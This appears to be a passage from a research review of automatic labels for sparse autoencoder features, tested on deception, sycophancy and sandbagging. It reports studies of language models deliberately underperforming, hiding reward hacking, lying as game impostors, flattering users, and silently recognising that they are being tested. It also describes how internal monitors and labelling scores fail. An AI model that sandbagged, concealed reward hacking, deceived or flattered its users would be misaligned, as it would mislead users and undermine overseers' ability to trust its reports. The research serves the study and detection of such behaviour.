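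An informal experiment tested features on *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. When Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to underperform, its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Goodfire's label "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" seems to describe exactly this behaviour. The experimenters chose 15 features by hand from their labels and steered with each. Some features related to sandbagging restored part of the lost accuracy, but so did a feature for Japanese emoticons. Two features whose labels mention optimal performance and accuracy had little effect. The experiment didn't compare these features with random directions, so the partial recovery can't be attributed to what the labels describe. Lin and colleagues' experiment on jailbreaks showed how much steering in a random direction can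 change a model's answers.

### Detecting a lie without controlling it

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play the game of that name, in which a few impostors hide among the crew and lie to avoid being voted out. They found two SAE features that detected deception well, but could not use them to make the model lie less. How far this supports automatic labels depends on how they chose the features. If they chose them by their automatic labels, this is one of the few cases in which a deception label predicted a model's own lies. If they tested many features on labelled game data and kept the best, the result shows only that such features exist.

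A feature can detect lying well without being useful for steering it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly analyse the input from those that mainly affect the output. A feature of the first kind could detect that the model's role calls for lying, while other parts of the model produce the lie. Templeton and colleagues found a similar gap between activity and effect on a simple factual question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten whose removal most changed the answer. A monitor needs only a feature that is reliably active during lies, but changing that feature can stop the lies only if it is also one of their causes.

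Researchers who report detection results also need to check what the feature detects. An informal comparison used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. The model read 3,573 pairs of prewritten answers to the same prompts. In each pair, one answer concealed the model's aim and the other confessed it. Of all 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers after a strict correction for the number of tests.

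The examples that activate these features suggest that they respond to familiar patterns in chatbot answers. One feature often fires on stock phrases in which a chatbot describes itself as an AI language model. Another fires on answers that praise the question and then avoid it. This second feature also distinguished the two kinds of answer in Llama without the special training, though the difference was only half as large, so at least part of the signal comes from how evasive answers are worded. Because the model was reading finished answers, the comparison can't show that these features would be active when it decides to conceal something.

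### Finding flattery without the label

Some researchers have a language model choose features by reading their labels. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) gives a model each feature's description and most activating tokens, and asks it to answer yes or no to whether the feature relates to sycophancy. The prompt defines sycophancy as putting agreement with the user's beliefs above honest and accurate information. This method depends on labels that mention the behaviour.

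In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the researchers used answers at seven levels of sycophancy, from rejection of the user to extreme flattery. They kept the Llama 3.1 8B features whose average activity never fell from one level to the next as answers moved away from neutral in either direction. They looked at the labels only afterwards and judged some adequate, others only partly adequate and a minority inadequate, so a search by label could have missed some of these features. They then ran the labelling again on their own data and refined the results by hand. The last column of the table below describes what the printed examples of each feature have in common.

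| Original label | Revised label | Shared by all the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical discussions about divine omnipotence and its paradoxes | Attributes god-like power and knowledge to the person flattered | "Omnipotent" or "omnipotence" |
| Technical discussions of icons in programming contexts | Sycophantic elevation of people to iconic or legendary status | The letters "icon", including in "iconoclastic" |
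| Potentially controversial or harmful content requiring careful responses | Grandiose, metaphorical language for elaborate praise | "Tapestry" or "tapestries" |

A search for "flattery" or "sycophancy" would have missed all three features. But the revised labels may be no more accurate. The new examples came from a collection full of flattery, so a feature for the letters "icon" would fire on flattering texts. Similarly, the BERT neuron's top sentences were about songs in one corpus and pockets in another. If the second feature responds to "icon", the original label about programming and the revised label about praise are both too narrow, because each reflects the texts the explainer was given.

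The features did detect the flattery in these texts, as a simple classifier using them sorted answers into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy. However, the most sycophantic answers are extreme, and one addresses the user as "Dearest Supreme Being". Another classifier, which used features from a simple comparison of two kinds of answer, also reached 98.3% but did worse on new subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the same answers with at most 63.9% accuracy. Part of that gap is probably due to the "neutral" answers, which another Gemini model rated as fairly sycophantic, at about 6 on a scale from −10 to 10.

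The features also track only part of what people mean by sycophancy. Their combined activity correlated at 0.75 with overt flattery and 0.71 with over-eagerness, but only at about 0.03 with agreement with the user's beliefs and with failure to correct false assumptions. The last two varied much less in the test answers, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, the features are not a reliable way to detect when a model politely agrees with a user's mistake.

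Steering was moderately successful. Each answer's score was the share of three signs of sycophancy it showed: validating the user, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's framing. Over 50 scenarios, switching off the selected SAE features gave an average score of 0.33, the same as the best anti-sycophancy prompt. Steering with directions found without an SAE scored 0.43. If the published spreads are standard deviations, this difference of 0.10 is about two standard errors. That overstates the evidence, because 0.33 was the best result from ten versions of the SAE method, which scored as high as 0.48.

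Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) found in *No Matter Who You Are* that features with no obvious link to flattery can control it. They looked for features that represent being in conversation with someone. They gave a model the same texts with an instruction either to reply or to continue the text. Without using labels, they then selected the feature whose activity rose most when the model replied and the one whose activity rose most when it continued the text.

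They then steered with each feature while the models responded to people asking whether they themselves had behaved badly. The table gives the scores for validating the person's feelings and point of view. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruct model is trained further to respond to users.

| Model | With the "continuing" feature | Unsteered | With the "replying" feature |
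|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that these features affect sycophancy only after the further training. The table supports this, but the results of another test are less clear. That test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it. For Llama's base model, the rate was 0.48 without steering, 0.52 with the "replying" feature and 0.29 with the "continuing" feature.

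In another experiment, a base model trained to respond to a speaker called "John" instead of "user" was about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John, so its sycophancy did not depend on whom it was addressing.

The "replying" feature influences flattery but would be poor at detecting it, because it should be active in nearly every conversation, flattering or not. A search for "flattery" could therefore miss the features that influence flattery most, even if every label in the SAE were accurate. In contrast, the two features from the *Among Us* game could detect deception but not control it.

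### Why might a "deception" feature stay silent during a lie?

The feature may track text about deception, much as the supposed reasoning features tracked words such as "separately". *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) lists the same worry about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The full prompt for the Secret Agenda game calls it a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so a feature that responded to any mention of deception should have been active on the rules, even if it was inactive during the speech. Measuring its activation on the rules and the speech separately would be an easy first check.

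The label could also be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might respond to unfaithful lovers in novels. It would then activate on stories of adultery in which nobody says anything false, but not on the rules of the game or the lie.

A third explanation is that no single feature represents lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that classifiers using all the SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B detected deception about as well as, or slightly worse than, classifiers using the original activations. The SAE had therefore kept most of the relevant information, even if no single feature carried it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) provides evidence against this explanation, since it found a few features that were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. But instructions to deceive and instructions to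 be truthful use different words, and the features might respond to those words.

Lies may also have too little in common for one feature to cover them. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 situations that put models under pressure to lie. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to detect half of the types of lie and tested them on the rest. Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types it included, but the AUC for new types was only between 0.70 and 0.75. The detectors seemed to have learned the surface form of each situation, such as a claim to be unable to do something. The study did not examine SAE features, so it is only indirect evidence that a feature might detect one kind of lie reliably and miss the others.

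The last explanation is that the label is right and the model does not represent its statement as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model given a role may instead represent something closer to playing a character who would deny the fact. The Secret Agenda game gives the model a role and explicit instructions to win, so a deception feature might be inactive there and still activate when the same model misleads a real user about its work.

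Each explanation predicts a different pattern of activity.

| Explanation | Text about deception | Lie told in a game | Lie told outside any role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature tracks text about deception | Active | Silent | Silent |
| The label is wrong | Mostly silent, but active on some other subject | Silent | Silent |
| Lying is spread over many features | Either | Silent or weak | Active on some kinds of lie only |
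| The model treats the lie as part of a role | Either | Silent | Active |

The cleanest way to test whether a feature responds to lying is to compare the same statement when it is true and when it is false. A researcher could have the model say "I am a Snail" in two games, one in which it is a snail and one in which it is a slug. A feature that is active only in the second game can't be responding to the statement itself. It could still be responding to the role rather than the lie, because the slug's instructions differ from the snail's.

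*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a set of statements from the game *Among Us* that can separate these two possibilities. Each statement has one label for whether the speaker is an impostor and another for whether the speaker knows the statement is false. Suppose a feature is active on the following shares of statements (the numbers are invented).

| | False statement | No false statement |
|---|---|---|
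| Impostor | 80% | 75% |
| Honest crew member | 20% | 15% |

If researchers compared only impostors' lies with honest crew members' true statements, the feature would have an AUC of (0.80 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825 and would look like a good lie detector. For impostors' statements alone, the AUC is (0.80 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525, close to guessing, because the feature responds to the speaker's role and hardly at all to whether the statement is a lie.

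The false statements by honest crew members are less natural than the others. Crew members rarely lie, so the researchers had the models replay the situation with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood, and a feature might respond to that instruction. The comparison among impostors avoids this problem because impostors lie without being told which falsehood to assert.

If lying is spread over many features, a classifier that uses all of them should detect lies that no single feature reveals, including kinds of lie that were not in its training data. Steering with several of the features together should also reduce lying more than steering with any one of them. The steering experiment would need random directions of equal size for comparison, and a check that the model can still play the game. When DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed three features at once, the model sometimes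 stopped lying, but it also lost most of its coherent speech.

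## Which methods produce more accurate labels?

Researchers have proposed changes to almost every step of the labelling pipeline. Some use harder texts for scoring, some let the explainer run experiments before it gives a final label, and some replace the example texts with evidence of how the feature affects the model's output. Most report higher scores, but the largest gains are on tests that closely resemble what the new method was designed to do well. Almost none report results separately for abstract and concrete features.

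### Harder negatives and labels in parts

Random negative examples are still common. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten per feature in July 2026, although EleutherAI had called them a weak test of a label's precision two years earlier. EleutherAI had also tried using texts that activate features with similar decoder directions as negatives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma and colleagues choose negative sentences that are similar to the activating ones, and report that these expose biases in existing labelling methods.

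Close negatives can expose an unreliable label that scores well with random negatives. Two of the invented "deception" features discussed earlier scored 0.965 with random negatives, though one fires on only a fifth of deceptive texts and the other fires on the words "lie", "fraud" and "trick". If the negatives for the first feature are deceptive texts it doesn't fire on, a scorer using the label "deception" will accept about 95% of them, and the score falls to (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.50. If the negatives for the second are deceptive texts without the three words, and the scorer accepts 90% of them, the score falls to 0.525. Either result would give a researcher reason to distrust the label. A new label would help for the second feature but not the first, and the scores don't show this difference.

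For flattery, similarity alone is not enough. The negatives also have to include enough context to show that the praise is sincere.

Vague labels need a different remedy. Annotators gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 of the features that McCann analysed. It is accurate for many of them but doesn't distinguish them from one another. Ma and colleagues therefore divide a label into separate components and refine it through a branching series of revisions. They report that both changes improve labels. A label with several components suits a feature with several meanings, such as the hypothetical one that fires on deception, recipes and football results. But a long enough list of components can cover any set of examples, even a random one, so the label has to be tested on texts that the explainer has not read.

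Ma and colleagues also studied how the complexity of features changes from layer to layer. However, a complex feature is not necessarily abstract, since a feature with three unrelated concrete meanings is also complex.

### Explainers that run experiments

An ordinary explainer model writes a label once and gets no feedback on whether it is right. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-5 tests its labels. GPT-5 reads the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate labels. For each candidate, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right, and the software runs that text through the model being studied and returns the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts the label, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries another text. At the end it combines the accepted labels, so a feature with several meanings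 can keep more than one.

These experiments corrected some labels that were too broad. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of the small model Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on test texts with "won't" and "don't", so the revised label mentions only "can't". The system also tested a feature related to locks in computer code on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate.

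Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on ten random features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both sets of labels. *Generative accuracy* measures how reliably texts written from the label activate the feature. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well the label predicts activations on existing text. Both scores are averaged over the four layers.

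| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose much less. This is partly because the system keeps a label only if texts written from it activate the feature, which is nearly the same test as generative accuracy.

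Han and colleagues do not report results for abstract features, and their printed examples concern words and code, but the results for separate layers give a hint. In Gemma 2 2B, SAGE's generative accuracy fell from 0.97 in layer 3 to 0.56 in layers 11 and 23, and in Qwen3-4B it fell from 0.54 to 0.23 and 0.28. Features in later layers tend to depend on more context, so they may be harder to label well even with experiments. But accuracy did not decline this way in GPT-OSS-20B, and with ten features per layer, a single feature can move an average by as much as 0.1.

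Parkhamchuk and Payne described a second agent on the forum LessWrong, but it brought no improvement. They first checked delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged 19 faulty. Of these, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then gave the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, tools to address these faults. It could write texts that should or should not activate a feature, build pairs of texts that differ only in the supposed trigger, look for counterexamples to its own label, and steer Gemma.

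Interpretability researchers also labeled the same features by hand, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The table shows average scores for 27 features.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, in one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

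The post's summary gives 58% for the experts and 82% and 84% for the other two, but the 58% is for detection alone, while the other figures are averages over all three scores. On the three-score average, the experts are about 14 to 16 points behind.

The agent spent much of its effort trying to raise its labels' scores. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature over five rounds, then reworded the label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%. It rarely steered the model, because labels that described a feature's effect on the output scored no better. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both delphi and the agent.

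The two agent studies do not contradict each other. SAGE's largest gain was in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne did not measure, and it improved only modestly on prediction, which they did. The studies also used different explainers. Agents are also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labeling an SAE with 16,384 features would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000, compared with about $3 at the rate that Paulo and colleagues estimate for one-pass labels. An agent is affordable for a few important features, such as those a safety team plans to monitor.

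### Were the experts wrong, or the scores?

Human experts had better tools than delphi, but their labels scored far worse. Either the experts misunderstood the features, or something about the way they write lowered their scores.

One case clearly suggests that the scores are at fault. Delphi labelled a feature as the phrase "so far", and this label got a detection score of 97.5%. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts' label, so a scorer that applied both correctly would find at least as many activating texts with the experts' label. That label could score lower only by matching more inactive texts. It would have to match about 80% of them to score 59%, but ordinary sentences very seldom contain "thus far" or "to date", so the scorer must have misapplied the experts' label.

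The experts' label for another feature, "anticipates the next token being related to applications", scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for delphi's description of the input. The scorer may not have made a mistake here, because detection tests how well a label predicts which texts activate a feature, and the experts' label describes what the model is about to write. A third label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%. An unrelated label should score about 50%, so the scorer seems to have applied this one backwards, unless the label itself is the opposite of the truth. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label held up when they tested it by hand.

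The embedding scores support the same reading. Embedding scoring compares the label with whole texts and involves no reasoning about conditions or exceptions. The experts came within two points of delphi on it, so they had evidently identified the right subjects. The large gaps appear only where a language model has to apply the label as a rule.

Human labels do not always score badly. In the experiment by Paulo and colleagues described earlier, they had the same median detection score as labels by Llama 3.1 70B. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts, by contrast, were told to cover weak activations and edge cases, mark clear boundaries and mention effects on the output, each of which makes a label longer and more conditional.

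This does not prove that the experts' labels were right. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for a good label and also judged that the experts' labels met them, and they do not count how often each label correctly predicts the feature's behaviour on new texts. Such a count would be easy to make. For each feature, someone could write sentences on which the two labels disagree, run them through the model, and check whether the feature fires, for example on "to date". This would not require a scorer.

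The result is more worrying for evaluative features than the "so far" case suggests, because accurate labels for them usually need a qualification, such as "praise that the speaker does not mean". If scorers handle qualifications badly, a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring label will tend to discard the part that makes the label evaluative.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also sorted the 27 features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% for the five features where one token had at least half of the activation, and 76.7% for the five where no token had as much as a tenth. Abstract features should mostly belong to the group with no dominant token, since no single word expresses the concept. This is some evidence that labels for abstract features score worse, but the group has only five features and probably includes noisy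 ones that no label would fit.

### Labels from the effect on the output

Example texts show when a feature fires but not how it affects the model's output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed in 2023 that neurons labelled by OpenAI's method lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). A label could predict when a neuron activates without predicting what would happen if someone changed the neuron's activity.

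Gur-Arieh and colleagues derive labels from the output instead. Their first method, *VocabProj*, uses the last step of a language model, which turns an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They apply that step to the feature's own decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_f$:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that converts vectors into token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model usually applies before this step. The highest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. An explainer writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. Finding these tokens takes one matrix multiplication and no corpus. The second method, *TokenChange*, holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 short random texts, and gives the explainer the tokens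 whose scores change most.

An accurate label may need to reflect both the text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words to do with war. A label based on only one of these facts would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

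Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against the model's output by steering the model with the labelled feature and with two random features, then having GPT-4o mini pick the set of texts that fitted the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAEs trained on the activation vectors between the layers of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from activating texts, 57% with labels from VocabProj and 55% with labels from TokenChange. Labels from activating texts did better on an input test, in which a model wrote sentences from the label and the feature had to fire more strongly on them than on neutral sentences. For Gemma 2, combining input and output evidence raised the results on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method.

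They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In 23 cases, they described different aspects of the same feature, as in the war example. In the remaining 23, the label from the output named a broader concept than the label from the activating texts. This last group is the study's closest result on abstract features, and it suggests that example texts sometimes make a feature look more concrete than it is. But a broader label is not necessarily more accurate, and the sample included only labels that had passed both tests.

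Output-based labels can also describe features that have no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as never active and wrote prompts from the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in SAEs trained between layers, but only 9% of the features in SAEs trained on another part of the network. In most cases, a single well-chosen token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

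The list of tokens could not separate a feature for insincere praise from one for sincere praise, because both would promote words such as "wise" and "magnificent". Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can only describe what the model's vocabulary expresses, and that they did not distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and concepts it suppresses. An explainer given the word "sincerely" from the suppressed end of the list could misinterpret what the feature does.

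Paulo and colleagues, who also cite the finding by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, turned the idea into a score. *Intervention scoring* measures how much easier a label is to guess after reading the model's steered output:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $p(z \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the label $z$ given a text. If steering raises the average log-probability of "words about reputation" from −12 to −9, the score is 3. Strong enough steering can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal steering strength, measured by how much the steering shifts the model's next-token predictions.

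This score suits features such as the one for words about reputation. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average than features with high fuzzing scores. The relation is weak, but discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score would remove some whose effect on the model is easy to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that around 15% of features are mainly about the output.

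### Explainers trained on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses experiments to train the explainer instead of running them for every feature. The method inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and has the model write a label for the direction. After initial training on Neuronpedia's labels, the model writes several candidate labels for each feature. Another model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Further training then teaches the explainer to prefer the candidate with the highest reward over a plausible one with a clearly lower reward.

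Across six layers in three models, the trained explainer's labels averaged 49% generative accuracy, compared with 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels from GPT-4o mini. Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 43%, so using a stronger explainer gives about three-quarters of the improvement. On a few of the other measures, Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 did better than the trained explainer's. Paulo and colleagues had found little benefit from a stronger explainer, perhaps because their scores used random negatives.

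The reward could make evaluative labels worse. It depends on the single strongest activation, so it can favour a label that describes only the most extreme examples. Suppose the invented feature for withheld information has two candidate labels, "deception" and "withheld information". Texts written from "deception" will be about fraud and affairs, which activate the feature most, while texts written from "withheld information" may be about recipes and job advertisements, which activate it less. The reward would then favour "deception", the wrong label, for the same reason an explainer shown only the top examples would choose it. Rewarding a label for texts that match the whole range of activations would avoid this.

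*SAEVerbalizer* also works from the decoder direction, but it trains only on existing Neuronpedia labels that a language model has filtered for quality. With equal amounts of training data, the version built on Gemma 3 27B agreed with Neuronpedia on 49% of well-supported labels at layer 16 but only 20% at layer 53. The paper states that agreement does not make a label correct. If Neuronpedia's labels tend to replace odd triggers with familiar concepts, a model trained to imitate them will probably do the same, and its labels will come without examples that a reader could check. Neither study reports its results separately for abstract features.

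### Judging a feature before naming it

Some features have no accurate label, and finding them first saves effort. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, described earlier, people identified the one inactive text among five in 65% of trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing. About a third of the 56 features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The features came from SAEs for a model with only 135 million parameters, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

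A variant of the test is relevant to labels that fit only the strongest examples. All five texts activate the feature, but four come from one tenth of its activation range and the fifth from another. If a feature means the same thing at every strength, nobody should be able to pick out the fifth more often than by chance. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak example from among four of the strongest in 51% of trials, so for many features the strongest examples look different from the rest. The withheld-information feature would probably show the same difference, since a form with "prefer not to say" ticked would stand out among four stories of fraud.

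The test can be run without a clear idea of what the feature means, which is both an advantage and a limit. For example, a feature that fires only on the word "trick" would pass easily. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that takes less compute and compares texts by their embedding vectors, but its scores agreed much less with people's judgments (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

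### Descriptions of whole activations

Anthropic has moved some of its effort away from fixed labels. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey explains that its interpretability team now puts less emphasis on decomposing models into parts and more on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output is a less dependable way to monitor them. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that tools for doing so underlie monitors Anthropic already runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

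Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The description covers everything the model represents at one token, so it can mention the situation as well as the topic, and no feature needs a permanent label. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods.

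The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description that includes "the speaker is flattering the user" may help the second model rebuild the vector only because flattery often accompanies what the vector represents. The wording of an evaluative description therefore needs the same testing as a label's, but the testing must be repeated for each activation, whereas a feature's label has to be tested only once.

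### Checking one "flattery" label

Someone who wants to rely on a single feature labelled "flattery" can combine these methods in an afternoon or two of work.

1. Read examples from every tenth of the activation range before looking at the label, and write down what they share. Try the odd-one-out test, including the version that mixes strong and weak examples. If no pattern appears, no wording will fix the label.

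2. List rival labels that would explain the same examples. For flattery, these include compliments in general, praise words such as "magnificent", and discussion of flattery.

3. Write about 20 texts of each kind on which the rivals disagree, with enough context to show whether the praise is sincere, and record whether the feature fires. The table gives the prediction of each label.

| Text | "Flattery" (insincere praise) | "Compliments to a person" | "Praise words" | "Discussion of flattery" |
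|---|---|---|---|---|
| A courtier who despises the king calls him magnificent | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| The same courtier says "No ruler has ever judged a case as you did" | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| An admirer sincerely calls a friend's singing magnificent | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A guest calls the soup magnificent | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| An essay explains how courtiers win favour | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

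4. Insert the feature's favourite words into unrelated texts, and paraphrase the flattering ones without those words. A feature that follows the words needs a label that names them.

5. Score the surviving label on at least a hundred activating texts from the whole range and a hundred close negatives, mostly sincere praise on which the feature is silent. Repeat with fresh texts, and compare the result with the scores of labels borrowed from neighbouring features.

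6. If the label is meant for steering, look at the tokens the feature promotes, then steer with it and with random directions of equal strength. Check whether the model agrees with false claims more often, as well as whether it pays more compliments.

7. Rewrite the label to state what the tests support, including its exceptions, even if the longer version gets a lower automatic score.

Testing a label on 20 texts of each kind can show that it is badly wrong, but that is too few to confirm that it is accurate. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the 20 examples of sincere praise, it could still activate on up to 14% of such texts, at the usual 95% confidence level. A monitor used on millions of conversations would need a much larger test, because even a 1% error rate on sincere thanks and congratulations would produce too many false alarms for people to review.
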